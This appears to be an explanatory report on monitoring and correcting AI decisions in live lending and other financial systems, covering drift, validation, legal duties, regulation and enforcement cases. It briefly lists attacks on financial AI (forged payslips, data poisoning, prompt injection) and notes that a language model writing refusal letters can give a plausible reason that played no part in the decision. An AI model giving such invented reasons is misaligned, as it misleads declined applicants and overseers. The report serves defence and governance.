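# Monitoring and correcting AI decisions in live financial systems

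## What can go wrong with a financial AI system after it goes live?

Financial firms use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to approve loans, block suspicious payments, set prices, place trades and answer customers. A system is in production once its outputs affect real customers, money or markets. A wrong decision can then do real damage, and the firm is responsible for it under a standard of care, which is the level of diligence that law, contract or a regulator expects of whoever makes a decision for or about someone else. Firms test their systems before launch, but data, customers and software keep changing afterwards, so firms also have to monitor live decisions and correct the wrong ones.

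### One loan decision from start to finish

Suppose a consumer lender receives 10,000 applications a month and approves 6,000 of them. The average loan is $5,000, so it lends $30 million a month. About 5% of its borrowers default, or 300 of each month's 6,000, and the lender learns which ones after about 12 months.

An applicant asks for a $5,000 loan through a lender's app. She types in her income and uploads a payslip, and the lender fetches her file from a credit bureau, a company that records how people repay their debts. Software turns these data into features, the numbers that a model takes as input. If she earns $3,200 a month and her existing debts take $800 of it, one feature is 800 / 3,200 = 0.25. Another might count the payments she missed in the past two years. The model, which the lender fitted to the records of past borrowers, combines all the features into a score, here a 6%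 estimated chance of default. A separate rule, which somebody at the lender chose, approves applicants who score below 10% and declines the rest, so she is approved and gets the money the same day.

The lender finds out a year later whether that was a good decision. Because of this label delay, it has made 72,000 loans worth $360 million by the time the first month's outcomes are in. The repayment records then become training data for the next version of the model. That data has no repayment records for the 4,000 people the lender declines each month, because nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. This is called the problem of selective labels.

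*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on attacks against financial AI, treats this whole chain as needing protection, not just the model, because the chain can amplify small errors. A score triggers further automated steps with little human oversight, and the results later become training data, so an error can last. If the lender's model wrongly rates seasonal workers as risky, the lender declines them and never collects the repayments that would have corrected the model.

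### Three types of system

The lender's credit model is a predictive model, which estimates a quantity and stays the same until the firm retrains or replaces it. Many predictive models are built from decision trees, which split cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), a review of practice at selected banks, names XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. These build trees one after another, with each new tree trained to reduce the errors left by the previous ones. The banks used such models to flag suspicious transactions and fraud, detect abnormal market movements and estimate how many borrowers would repay early.

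Other systems learn from their own actions while they run. Suppose the lender lets software pick each customer's interest rate between 9% and 15%. The software offers a rate, records whether the customer accepts, and shifts later offers towards the rates that have earned more. It must sometimes offer a rate that does not currently look best to learn what happens, which is called exploration. Its behaviour can change between Monday and Friday even though nobody has released a new version.

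A language-model agent is a large language model, trained on text to produce text, that the firm connects to functions for looking up an account, sending a message or starting a payment. These functions are called tools. At the lender, an agent might process an email from a customer who has lost her job, fetch her loan record and draft a plan with lower payments. The agent doesn't produce a single score to compare with a cut-off, and its input can be anything a person can write.

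These types overlap in practice. A credit model that retrains every night on the latest repayments comes close to learning from its own actions, and an agent may use that credit model as a tool.

### How many firms use them

The most detailed recent figures come from a survey run jointly by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK firms treat customers and markets. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports the results. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of the systems that firms reported. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024, that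 most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, and that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

Adoption rates depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. Taiwan's regulator surveyed all 383 financial institutions and related bodies and found that only 43% used AI, though 87% of domestic banks did, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (2026) reported in *金管會公布最新AI使用調查結果 生成式AI使用比率大增至76%*. In Britain, the UK Government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey of early 2025 in which 21% of finance and real-estate firms had adopted AI, at a time when the Bank and the FCA were reporting about 75%. Large firms adopt AI far more than small ones, and the top ten respondents to the 2026 survey accounted for 43% of all reported systems. The 86% is best read as a figure for the established, regulated firms that most customers deal with. Few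 better figures are on the way, since only 24% of the financial authorities in a worldwide survey collected data on the industry's use of AI, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

Agents are common but have little power so far. In the British survey, 80% of full respondents had deployed them, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, and 2% had given them broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. Firms may give them more power in future. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* (2026) reports that 30% of the 20 large financial groups surveyed by Hong Kong's securities regulator in July and August 2026 were using agents, some of them in trading-related work. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance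 Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes a federal supervisor as saying that American banks "may consider expanding their use" of generative AI and agents to material financial decisions.

### Five kinds of failure

Go back to the applicant with the 6% score. Her loan can turn out to be a mistake in several unrelated ways.

The conditions a model was built for may change, which is called drift. Suppose a large employer in a town closes, and residents with a certain income, debts and credit history, who used to default 6% of the time, now default 9% of the time. The model makes the same calculation as last year, but the relation between its inputs and the outcome has changed. Drift also includes changes in the inputs themselves, such as a wave of younger applicants after an advertising campaign.

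Someone may tamper with an input. Suppose a loan applicant earns $2,000 a month but edits her payslip to show $3,200. The software computes her debt ratio as 0.25 instead of 0.40, and her score comes out at 6% instead of 14%. The model may still be as accurate as ever on honest applications. Zeng and colleagues sort attacks on financial AI into 17 subtypes, only some of which involve altering an input at the moment of decision. An attacker can also plant false records in the training data so that the next version of the model learns the wrong decision boundary, hide instructions in text that a language model reads (prompt injection), or pass an identity check with faked images. These subtypes cover what researchers have shown to be possible, and don't measure how often such fraud happens at real lenders.

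The system may be experimenting. To test whether the 10% cut-off is too strict, the lender's software could approve 100 of the 4,000 applicants it would normally reject each month. If a fifth of them default, the lender loses up to $100,000 of principal, which may be a fair price for what it learns. The experiment becomes a problem when nobody has set a limit on it or considered how those 20 borrowers would be affected by a loan they cannot repay.

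An input may be accurate but unusual. A farmer who sells one crop a year has no income for eleven months. His debt ratio is tiny in the month he sells. In the other months, calculating it means dividing by zero, so the software substitutes a filler value. The model still returns a score, and it looks just like a salaried clerk's, even though the training data contained almost no farmers.

The firm's own software or settings can also be wrong, even when the model works properly and nobody has lied. Suppose a programmer switches the income field from monthly to yearly. The applicant's ratio then falls from 0.25 to 0.02. Or suppose an employee types 1.0 instead of 0.10 for the cut-off. The lender then approves almost everybody, which adds 4,000 loans a month, or about $670,000 a day.

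These failures can look alike on a dashboard. If the approval rate climbs from 60% to 66%, adding 600 loans a month, there are several possible causes. Incomes may have risen, a template for forged payslips may be circulating, or the firm may have expanded an experiment. A new sales partner may be sending in applicants unlike any in the training data, or somebody may have changed a unit. The right response depends on the cause. Retraining on fresh data suits drift, but after a wave of forgeries it would lead the next model to associate high incomes with default, which would harm honest applicants. If the cause is a wrong unit, undoing the change makes the old model work again. Zeng and colleagues point out that manipulation can cause slow drift without raising an immediate alarm, so the scores alone may not show whether a firm is facing manipulation or ordinary drift.

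### Why validation before launch cannot rule them out

Validation checks whether a model is good enough to launch, and is preferably done by people who did not build it. A lender would typically take some past loans that the developers kept out of training, say 20,000, and compare the defaults the model predicts with those that occurred. A good result is evidence about those borrowers, that version of the model, and the surrounding software as it stood on the day of the test.

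All five failures can arise outside those limits. Data on last year's loans cannot reflect a factory closure that happens next year. A forger can wait until the system launches, then submit fake payslips until one is accepted. A system that learns from its own actions changes after validators have examined it. An update can also introduce a wrong unit a month after they sign off.

Testing can miss faults that only rare, honest inputs trigger. Suppose a fault affects one application in 6,667. The chance that a random sample of 20,000 misses it is (1 − 1/6,667)^20,000, or about 5%. So a lender that tests 20,000 cases and finds nothing cannot confidently exclude a fault of that frequency, which would affect about 18 people a year at 120,000 applications. A larger sample lowers the chance of missing the fault, but never to zero. The calculation also assumes that future applicants resemble past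 ones, which drift makes untrue.

Validation is still useful. Running a few applications through the entire chain would catch many unit errors, and replaying loans from an earlier recession gives some idea of how the model would behave in another. The Singapore review describes validation and monitoring as separate steps and considers both good practice. It found that most banks were updating their policies as AI developed, and some had added new policies for models that update themselves on new data.

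Doubts about validation are greater for agents and generative AI. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that, at roundtables in late 2025, several participants from regulated firms said their traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable in its current form as such systems spread. That approach depends on understanding how a model's inputs map to its outputs, which they did not think would remain workable as models became more complex. Some wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Firms have an obvious interest in lighter validation, so their view alone is weak evidence, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the American supervisor in Goodwin's account, also lists validation among the open problems of advanced AI.

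When a firm buys an AI system instead of building it, knowing what it is validating is even harder. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that British firms rated as highly material. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for third-party systems.

### Monitoring, robustness testing and remediation

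A firm still has to monitor the system after launch. This means measuring the inputs, decisions and outcomes of cases the system has already handled and comparing them with what the firm expected. The lender might track its approval rate daily, the spread of incomes weekly and defaults as they come in.

A robustness test covers cases that have not happened yet or are too rare to show up. The lender runs a copy of the live system on noisy, unusual, missing or hostile inputs and checks whether its decisions stay correct. For example, the lender could submit the farmer's application once for each month of the year and see whether the decision changes.

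Remediation follows when either check fails. It means containing the fault, repairing its cause and putting right the decisions it affected. The lender might replace the system with a fallback, either a simpler model or a human process, while engineers look for the error.

These activities depend on one another. Suppose the monthly-to-yearly mistake runs for nine days before a jump in approvals reveals it, and about 3,000 people apply in that time. If the lender stored the inputs, model version and cut-off for every decision, it can rerun all 3,000 with the right unit and find each loan it should not have made. Without those records, it can fix the software but can't correct the decisions already made. The lender also needs to test the robustness of the fix before it goes live, and of the fallback, which may have sat unused for a year. Afterwards, it may need to set a new baseline for the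 approval rate. The next round of tests should cover whatever the incident revealed, in this case a unit that changed without anyone noticing.

Firms do less to monitor and review AI systems after launch than to check them beforehand. Lewis Silkin reports that in the British survey, human approval, review before deployment and supplier checks were widespread, while ongoing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common. The FCA saw a similar pattern when it looked at firms' own testing during 2026. *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the regulator expects firms to stress-test their AI systems and keep fallback options, but found that some had added governance only after deployment or had not updated their monitoring when the system changed.

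## What standard of care must an automated financial decision meet?

The standard of care for an automated financial decision depends on the type of firm responsible for it. Lenders, investment advisers and brokers owe their customers different duties, which apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. Financial supervisors have also issued guidance on monitoring models, but much of it creates no enforceable duty.

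### Reasonable care

In negligence law, a firm is liable if it owed someone a duty of care, did less than a reasonable firm would have done, and so caused a loss. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Suppose an automatic check that income is recorded in the right units would cost a lender $20,000 a year, and that without it there is a 5% chance each year of an error that costs $2 million. The expected loss is then $100,000 a year, and a lender that skipped the check would struggle to show that it had acted reasonably. Showing that competitors skip it too wouldn't help much. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for a loss at sea because their tugs had no working radios, although the industry had no general custom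 of carrying them.

Negligence law gives borrowers limited protection because many American courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties who have a contract. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that a lender owed a borrower no duty of care when handling his request to change his mortgage terms. An applicant whom a lender wrongly declines will usually do better with a claim under a statute.

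Negligence is a more promising claim when a system gives people wrong information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages. The ruling concerned a small claim outside finance and binds no court, but a lender whose AI agent gave a customer the wrong deadline for a hardship plan could expect the same argument.

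### Advisers and brokers

An investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to serve the client's interests and not put its own ahead of them. In a 2019 interpretation of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, said this duty includes monitoring the client's investments over the course of the relationship. How much monitoring is required depends on what the adviser and client agreed. An adviser that charges a yearly fee to manage a portfolio has to keep monitoring it, while one hired to write a single financial plan generally does not.

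Robo-advisers, whose software manages portfolios with little human contact, usually charge a continuing fee, so they have a continuing duty. If the nightly job that rebalances portfolios stops running, the adviser may breach that duty even if its investment model is excellent. In 2025 the SEC used the Advisers Act against the fund manager Two Sigma, which had not fixed known weaknesses in the controls over its trading models.

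A broker's duty is narrower than an adviser's. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020, a broker that recommends an investment to a retail customer must use reasonable diligence, care and skill, and must have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest. The test applies at the time of the recommendation. If an app recommends a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds, and two years of rising markets turn it into 75% shares, an adviser with a continuing mandate should notice the change, but a broker normally has no duty to do so unless it agreed to monitor the account.

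An app that automatically sends 50,000 recommendations a week must meet the care obligation for each one, so its owner needs to know every week whether the system still works.

### Fair lending and the reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. A lender can break this law with a model that uses none of these traits as inputs, because other inputs may be proxies for them. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, where the lender treats someone differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than others without sufficient business justification.

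In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Act. Disparate impact can still violate state law, as the Earnest case below illustrates.

Regulation B also gives declined applicants the right to know why. The lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it declines her, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet internal standards is not enough. The rule has no exception for models that are hard to explain.

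Producing those reasons takes some calculation. Take the applicant from the first section, with her real income of $2,000, a debt ratio of 0.40 and a 14% estimated chance of default. Suppose she has also missed one payment. The lender compares her with a reference applicant who has a debt ratio of 0.25, no missed payments and a score of 4%, and then changes one feature at a time:

- With only the debt ratio raised to 0.40, the score goes from 4% to 8%.
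- With only the missed payment added, it goes from 4% to 6%.
- With both changes, it reaches 14%.

If the lender changes the debt ratio first, debt accounts for 4 points and the missed payment for 6. If it adds the missed payment first, debt accounts for 8 points and the missed payment for 2. Averaging the two orders gives debt 6 points of the 10-point gap and the missed payment 4. These averages are called Shapley values. The letter should therefore list her debts relative to her income first and the missed payment second.

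The listed reasons depend on the reference applicant. If the lender compared her with someone whose debt ratio was also 0.40, debt would not be on the list. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one comparison, including one with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. A lender should fix its method in advance so that it can't pick whichever reference gives the most convenient letter.

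Wrong data can also lead a lender to give the wrong reasons for a denial. Suppose the software treats a monthly income of $3,200 as a yearly one. It then computes a monthly income of $267 and a debt ratio of about 3.0, and the lender declines a good applicant for excessive debts she doesn't have. If the lender uses a language model to write its letters, the model can also produce a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The reasons need to come from the scoring system, and the language model should at most put them into plain words.

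### The comparison with human decisions

Singapore has tried to state a standard for automated decisions directly. In 2018 its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued 14 principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT), according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. Under these principles, firms should hold AI-driven decisions to at least the same ethical standards as human decisions, review models regularly for accuracy and unintended bias, and give people a way to question a decision and have it reviewed.

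Matching the average human error rate wouldn't satisfy this principle. Suppose human loan officers wrongly decline 8 of every 100 good applicants and the model wrongly declines 5. The model makes fewer errors, but if most of them fall on seasonal workers whom a loan officer would have phoned, those workers are treated worse than before. A flaw in the model can also affect more applicants, because an officer with an odd prejudice might affect 20 files a day, while the lender's model handles about 333.

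FEAT is voluntary, and its wording lets a firm decide which human standard applies. A bank whose loan officers were careless could meet the principle with a model held to the same low standard. The principle is useful in practice because a reviewer can ask whether the firm would accept a particular decision, on the same evidence, from a member of staff.

### American supervisors and SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that American banks had followed since 2011. Its replacement is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2.

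The agencies describe ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. If it doesn't, the bank may need to adjust the model, correct its output, or rebuild it. The agencies also expect banks to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes, using thresholds the banks set themselves. They don't specify any threshold, minimum frequency or situation in which a bank must stop using a model.

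Examiners also can't enforce the text. Non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote still allows action against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't fault a bank merely for having no monthly monitoring report, but could act if the bank's neglect were serious enough to count as unsafe.

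Much of what could go wrong at the lender falls outside the guidance. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the lender lends $360 million a year. They exclude generative and agentic AI, and they also exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software from the definition of a model. The guidance would cover the lender's default score, but probably not the calculation of the debt ratio or the rule that applies the 10% cut-off. The wrong unit and the mistyped cut-off described in the first section would occur in those two steps. For tools outside the scope, the agencies leave each bank to choose suitable controls based on its own risk management practices.

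SR 26-2 does not mention input tampering. It refers to the quality and relevance of data, which would cover an income field that applicants often leave blank, but a forged payslip can meet that standard. SR 11-7 came somewhat closer to addressing this by telling banks to let only approved people alter a model's code and to log every change. The new text has no equivalent instruction.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and announced that the agencies would request information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned, and there was no sign of it by November 2026. The FDIC has published its own request, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program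 as AI threats grow* reports that it concerns examinations of banks' information technology.

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a document for examiners that sets out 16 components of AI supervision, mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. It calls the technology "super intelligence", following a recent presidential order, but the term covers the same systems that earlier law called AI. The main idea is that controls should grow with the consequences of a failure. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists real-time credit decisions among the uses that may get closer attention.

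This framework addresses monitoring and tampering more directly than the April guidance does. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners may consider whether monitoring covers rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications change its behaviour. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that the threats named in the framework include prompt injection and the poisoning of data and models. However, the OCC created no new requirement or expectation, and it does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

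American banks can find guidance on tampering mainly in a text about language models and agents, although a forged payslip can just as easily cause an ordinary credit model to produce a wrong decision.

Examiners can still ask banks about their controls. CNA, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that supervisors were asking banks whether they had kill switches, which immediately stop a system from acting. By October, supervisors had moved on to asking how banks limit, audit and shut down agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, so they are better evidence of supervisors' concerns than of what supervisors will require.

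### Singapore, the European Union and Britain

Singapore published broader guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and the expected controls include testing, human oversight, cybersecurity, monitoring and change management, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). A firm remains accountable for AI that a supplier built or runs. If the firm can't bring the risk within its own limits, it should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the service.

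Firms should meet the expectations on board oversight, inventories and risk assessment from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's whole life cycle, including monitoring, by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms the later date. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* describes the draft, which proposed 12 months for everything, so the life-cycle controls, which matter most for live decisions, got an extra year. MAS also plans to consult firms in 2027 about further guidance on agents.

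These are guidelines, and under MAS's general approach a firm does not commit an offence or face a civil penalty merely for departing from guidelines. But MAS can take the departure into account when it assesses the firm's risk. This gives a Singapore bank a reason to comply that the American guidance mostly does not provide.

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must withstand errors, faults and attempts by outsiders to change their results. The article lists poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. If a system keeps learning after launch,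 its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions.

The Act divides monitoring between two parties. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The deployer, which uses the system, must monitor its operation, and must suspend use and inform the provider if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer. A bank can largely meet its monitoring duty as a deployer by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes, so the Act may change less at a well-run bank than at an unregulated supplier.

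Credit-scoring firms were due to meet these duties from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the deadline to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. From then, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large firms.

Britain has no comparable AI law and relies on general duties. Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and monitor whether customers get them. A lender would therefore need to know both whether its model predicts default accurately and whether its borrowers can afford their loans. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied model risk principles since May 2024 to banks that use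 approved internal models to calculate their capital.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also entitles people to contest significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement and to have a human intervene. The British senior managers regime makes a named executive answerable for each major area of a firm. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can act against the executive if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An executive in charge of automated lending therefore has a personal interest in having records of what was checked and when.

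### The dispute over light guidance

American banks had asked for something like SR 26-2. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, wrote that the 2011 guidance remained an effective foundation but that clarifying it would reduce barriers to AI adoption. The agencies argue that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another. A mortgage bank that learns about defaults after a year has little reason to monitor on the same schedule as a card issuer that sees fraud within days.

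Excessive caution also does harm. American Banker's opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* credits the new guidance with recognising the risk of not using models. A bank that delays a better credit model for a year to complete paperwork keeps declining people the model would have approved. According to the article, the guidance excludes generative AI because the technology changes too quickly for a fixed framework, but banks still have to govern it.

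ASIFMA (2026), an Asian financial industry association, made the same complaint in Singapore, objecting that the draft guidelines could require full governance for low-impact internal tools such as anomaly detection. MAS partly met the objection. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), the final text requires only basic policies for uses such as proofreading emails and summarising internal meetings, but stricter controls for credit decisions and insurance underwriting. Anomaly detection is a poor example of a low-impact tool, though, because it may be how the lender monitors its approval rate. If the detector fails silently, a wrong unit could go unnoticed for weeks.

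Critics reply that light guidance leaves the hardest questions to the firms. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes that point, especially about AI agents. It cites a 978% rise in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but such lawsuits were rare in 2021, before the technology spread, and the figure isn't limited to banks. FedScoop reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the three agencies to rescind policy changes that curb examiners' enforcement powers, arguing that the changes would leave banks more vulnerable to cyber threats.

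The critics have the better argument on when examiners can object, because a lender learns its results only after a delay. If an examiner must wait until missing monitoring becomes an unsafe practice or leads to a violation, the objection may come after the damage. The industry has the better argument on methods and thresholds, because no single number would suit every model. A short list of minimum duties would avoid that difficulty. For example, almost any firm could record its inputs, settings and model version for each decision and control who may change them. Nobody yet has good evidence on whether banks monitor less under the new guidance, which is only months old.

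### Three enforcement cases

Two of the clearest cases about failed monitoring involved ordinary software that applied fixed rules. Both concern tax-loss harvesting. Suppose a client bought a fund for $10,000 and it is now worth $9,000. Selling it produces a $1,000 loss, which can save $250 at a tax rate of 25%, and the client then buys a similar fund to stay invested. But under the wash sale rule in American tax law, she can't claim the loss now if she buys substantially the same investment within 30 days before or after the sale.

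Wealthfront, a robo-adviser with more than $11 billion under management, told clients that it would monitor all their accounts for transactions that might trigger wash sales. The SEC's 2018 order found that for more than three years it had not done so. Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in the programme. That figure counts accounts with at least one wash sale, so it doesn't measure how much clients lost. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings, which also covered improper advertising and weak compliance. The SEC didn't need to show that the trading algorithm was poor, because the firm had promised monitoring that it didn't carry out.

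Betterment, another robo-adviser, told clients that its software scanned their accounts daily for losses to harvest, then switched to every other day without informing them. An engineer might regard that change as routine, but it made the firm's statement untrue. The SEC's 2023 order also described a programming constraint that affected some clients and two coding errors that stopped the software from harvesting some losses. Together these problems affected more than 25,000 accounts between 2016 and 2019 and cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits, or roughly $160 per account. Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty for distribution to affected clients, also without admitting or denying the findings.

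According to the state authorities, the Earnest case did involve AI. In July 2025 Earnest, a student lender, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that it had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate of the college an applicant had attended. According to the attorney general, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. An ordinary automatic rule also rejected applicants because of their immigration status, and some refusal letters allegedly failed to give accurate reasons.

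No court tested those allegations, but the settlement still gives a good idea of what a state regulator considers reasonable. It requires Earnest to set up a system of testing, controls and risk assessments for its models and to report to the attorney general. The college default rate shows why models have to be tested on their results. It plausibly predicts repayment and isn't a measure of race, so someone who read only the list of inputs could easily have approved it.

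### From duties to indicators

To act on these duties, the lender has to decide in advance what it will measure, what result is unacceptable, who will respond and how. The table below sets this out for its loan system. Some rows are drawn from Singapore or the EU and go beyond what American law requires. The table lists owners by job title, and the lender would add a person's name next to each, with a deputy for holidays.

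Several limits are based on the size of ordinary random variation. The lender receives about 333 applications a day and normally approves 60%. The standard deviation of the daily approval rate, a measure of its typical random swing, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 333), or about 2.7 percentage points. Daily limits set three standard deviations either side of 60%, at 52% and 68%, would produce about one false alarm a year but would usually miss a rise to 66%. Over a week of 2,333 applications, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point, so weekly limits of 57% and 63% would catch that rise. The lender needs both daily and weekly limits. The calculation assumes that applicants arrive independently and the usual mix doesn't vary, so the lender should check the limits against its own past data before relying on them.

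The limit for defaults works the same way. The model predicts 300 defaults among 6,000 loans, with a standard deviation of about 17, which puts the upper limit at 350. Default counts arrive a year late, so they can't be the only indicator.

For fair lending, the table divides one group's approval rate by the rate of the group approved most often. If the lender approves 48% of one group and 62% of another, the ratio is 0.77. The limit of 0.80 is a rule of thumb from employment law, and meeting it gives a lender no legal protection. Since American lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending, they often estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds error. A ratio below the limit calls for an investigation but doesn't prove discrimination.

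The check on refusal letters covers every letter because a sample could miss too many errors. If staff examined 200 of the month's 4,000 letters and found no mistakes, up to 1.5%, or 60 a month, could plausibly still be wrong. Software can recompute the reasons for all 4,000 at little cost, so staff can spend their time checking whether an applicant would understand them.

| Duty | Indicator | Limit | Owner | Required response |
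|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care in each decision | Approval rate, daily and weekly | Outside 52–68% in a day or 57–63% in a week | Head of lending operations | Find the cause the same day; send new applications to the fallback if it remains unknown |
| Ongoing monitoring of the model | Defaults among each month's 6,000 loans after 12 months | More than 350 | Head of model validation | Recalibrate or rebuild the model; consider a stricter cut-off meanwhile |
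| Fair lending | Approval rate of each group divided by the highest group's rate, monthly | Below 0.80 | Fair-lending officer | Identify the inputs responsible within 10 working days; test a less unequal model |
| Specific reasons for a refusal | Letters whose reasons differ from a fresh calculation; age of each unanswered application | Any difference; any application unanswered after 25 days | Head of customer communications | Stop the faulty letters, send corrected ones and decide overdue cases by hand |
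| Keeping promises to customers | Promised checks that ran, as a share of those due | Below 100% | Chief compliance officer | Run the missed check; approve and disclose any planned change before it takes effect |
| Resistance to input tampering | Payslips that disagree with bank or employer records by more than 10%, weekly | More than twice the usual share | Head of fraud | Verify affected incomes by hand; keep suspect cases out of the training data |
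| Control of software and settings | Changes to code, units or the cut-off without two recorded approvals | Any | Head of engineering | Undo the change and rerun every decision it affected |
| At least the human ethical standard (FEAT) | Refusals that an experienced loan officer would reverse, from 100 reviewed blind each month | More than in the same review of human decisions | Head of underwriting | Send similar cases to a person until the cause is clear |
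| Limits on an agent's authority | Agent actions outside its written list of permitted actions | Any | Head of customer operations | Use the kill switch, preserve the records and reverse the action where possible |

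## How can a firm tell that decisions are getting worse before the outcomes are known?

A lender that waits for defaults takes a year to learn that a month's lending was bad. It can get earlier warnings from its applications, its scores and its borrowers' first payments, but these measure the quality of its decisions only indirectly. Some kinds of deterioration don't show up in the earliest signals.

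### The cost of label delay

Suppose that from January, 7.5% of the lender's new borrowers default instead of 5%. Each month's 6,000 loans then include 150 extra defaults. By the time the lender knows how January's loans turned out, it has lent $9 million to 1,800 extra defaulters.

Loan outcomes take time to appear partly because of how banks define default. They usually count a customer as in default after three missed payments in a 12-month cycle, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). Firms that wait for a loan to mature wait even longer, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay in consumer credit at 12 to 36 months.

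Fraud labels arrive sooner, but the delay varies. Investigators check a small number of alerts almost at once, while the labels for most card transactions come days later (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*). When customers dispute payments and banks investigate, confirmation can take one to six months (Mastercard researchers Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*).

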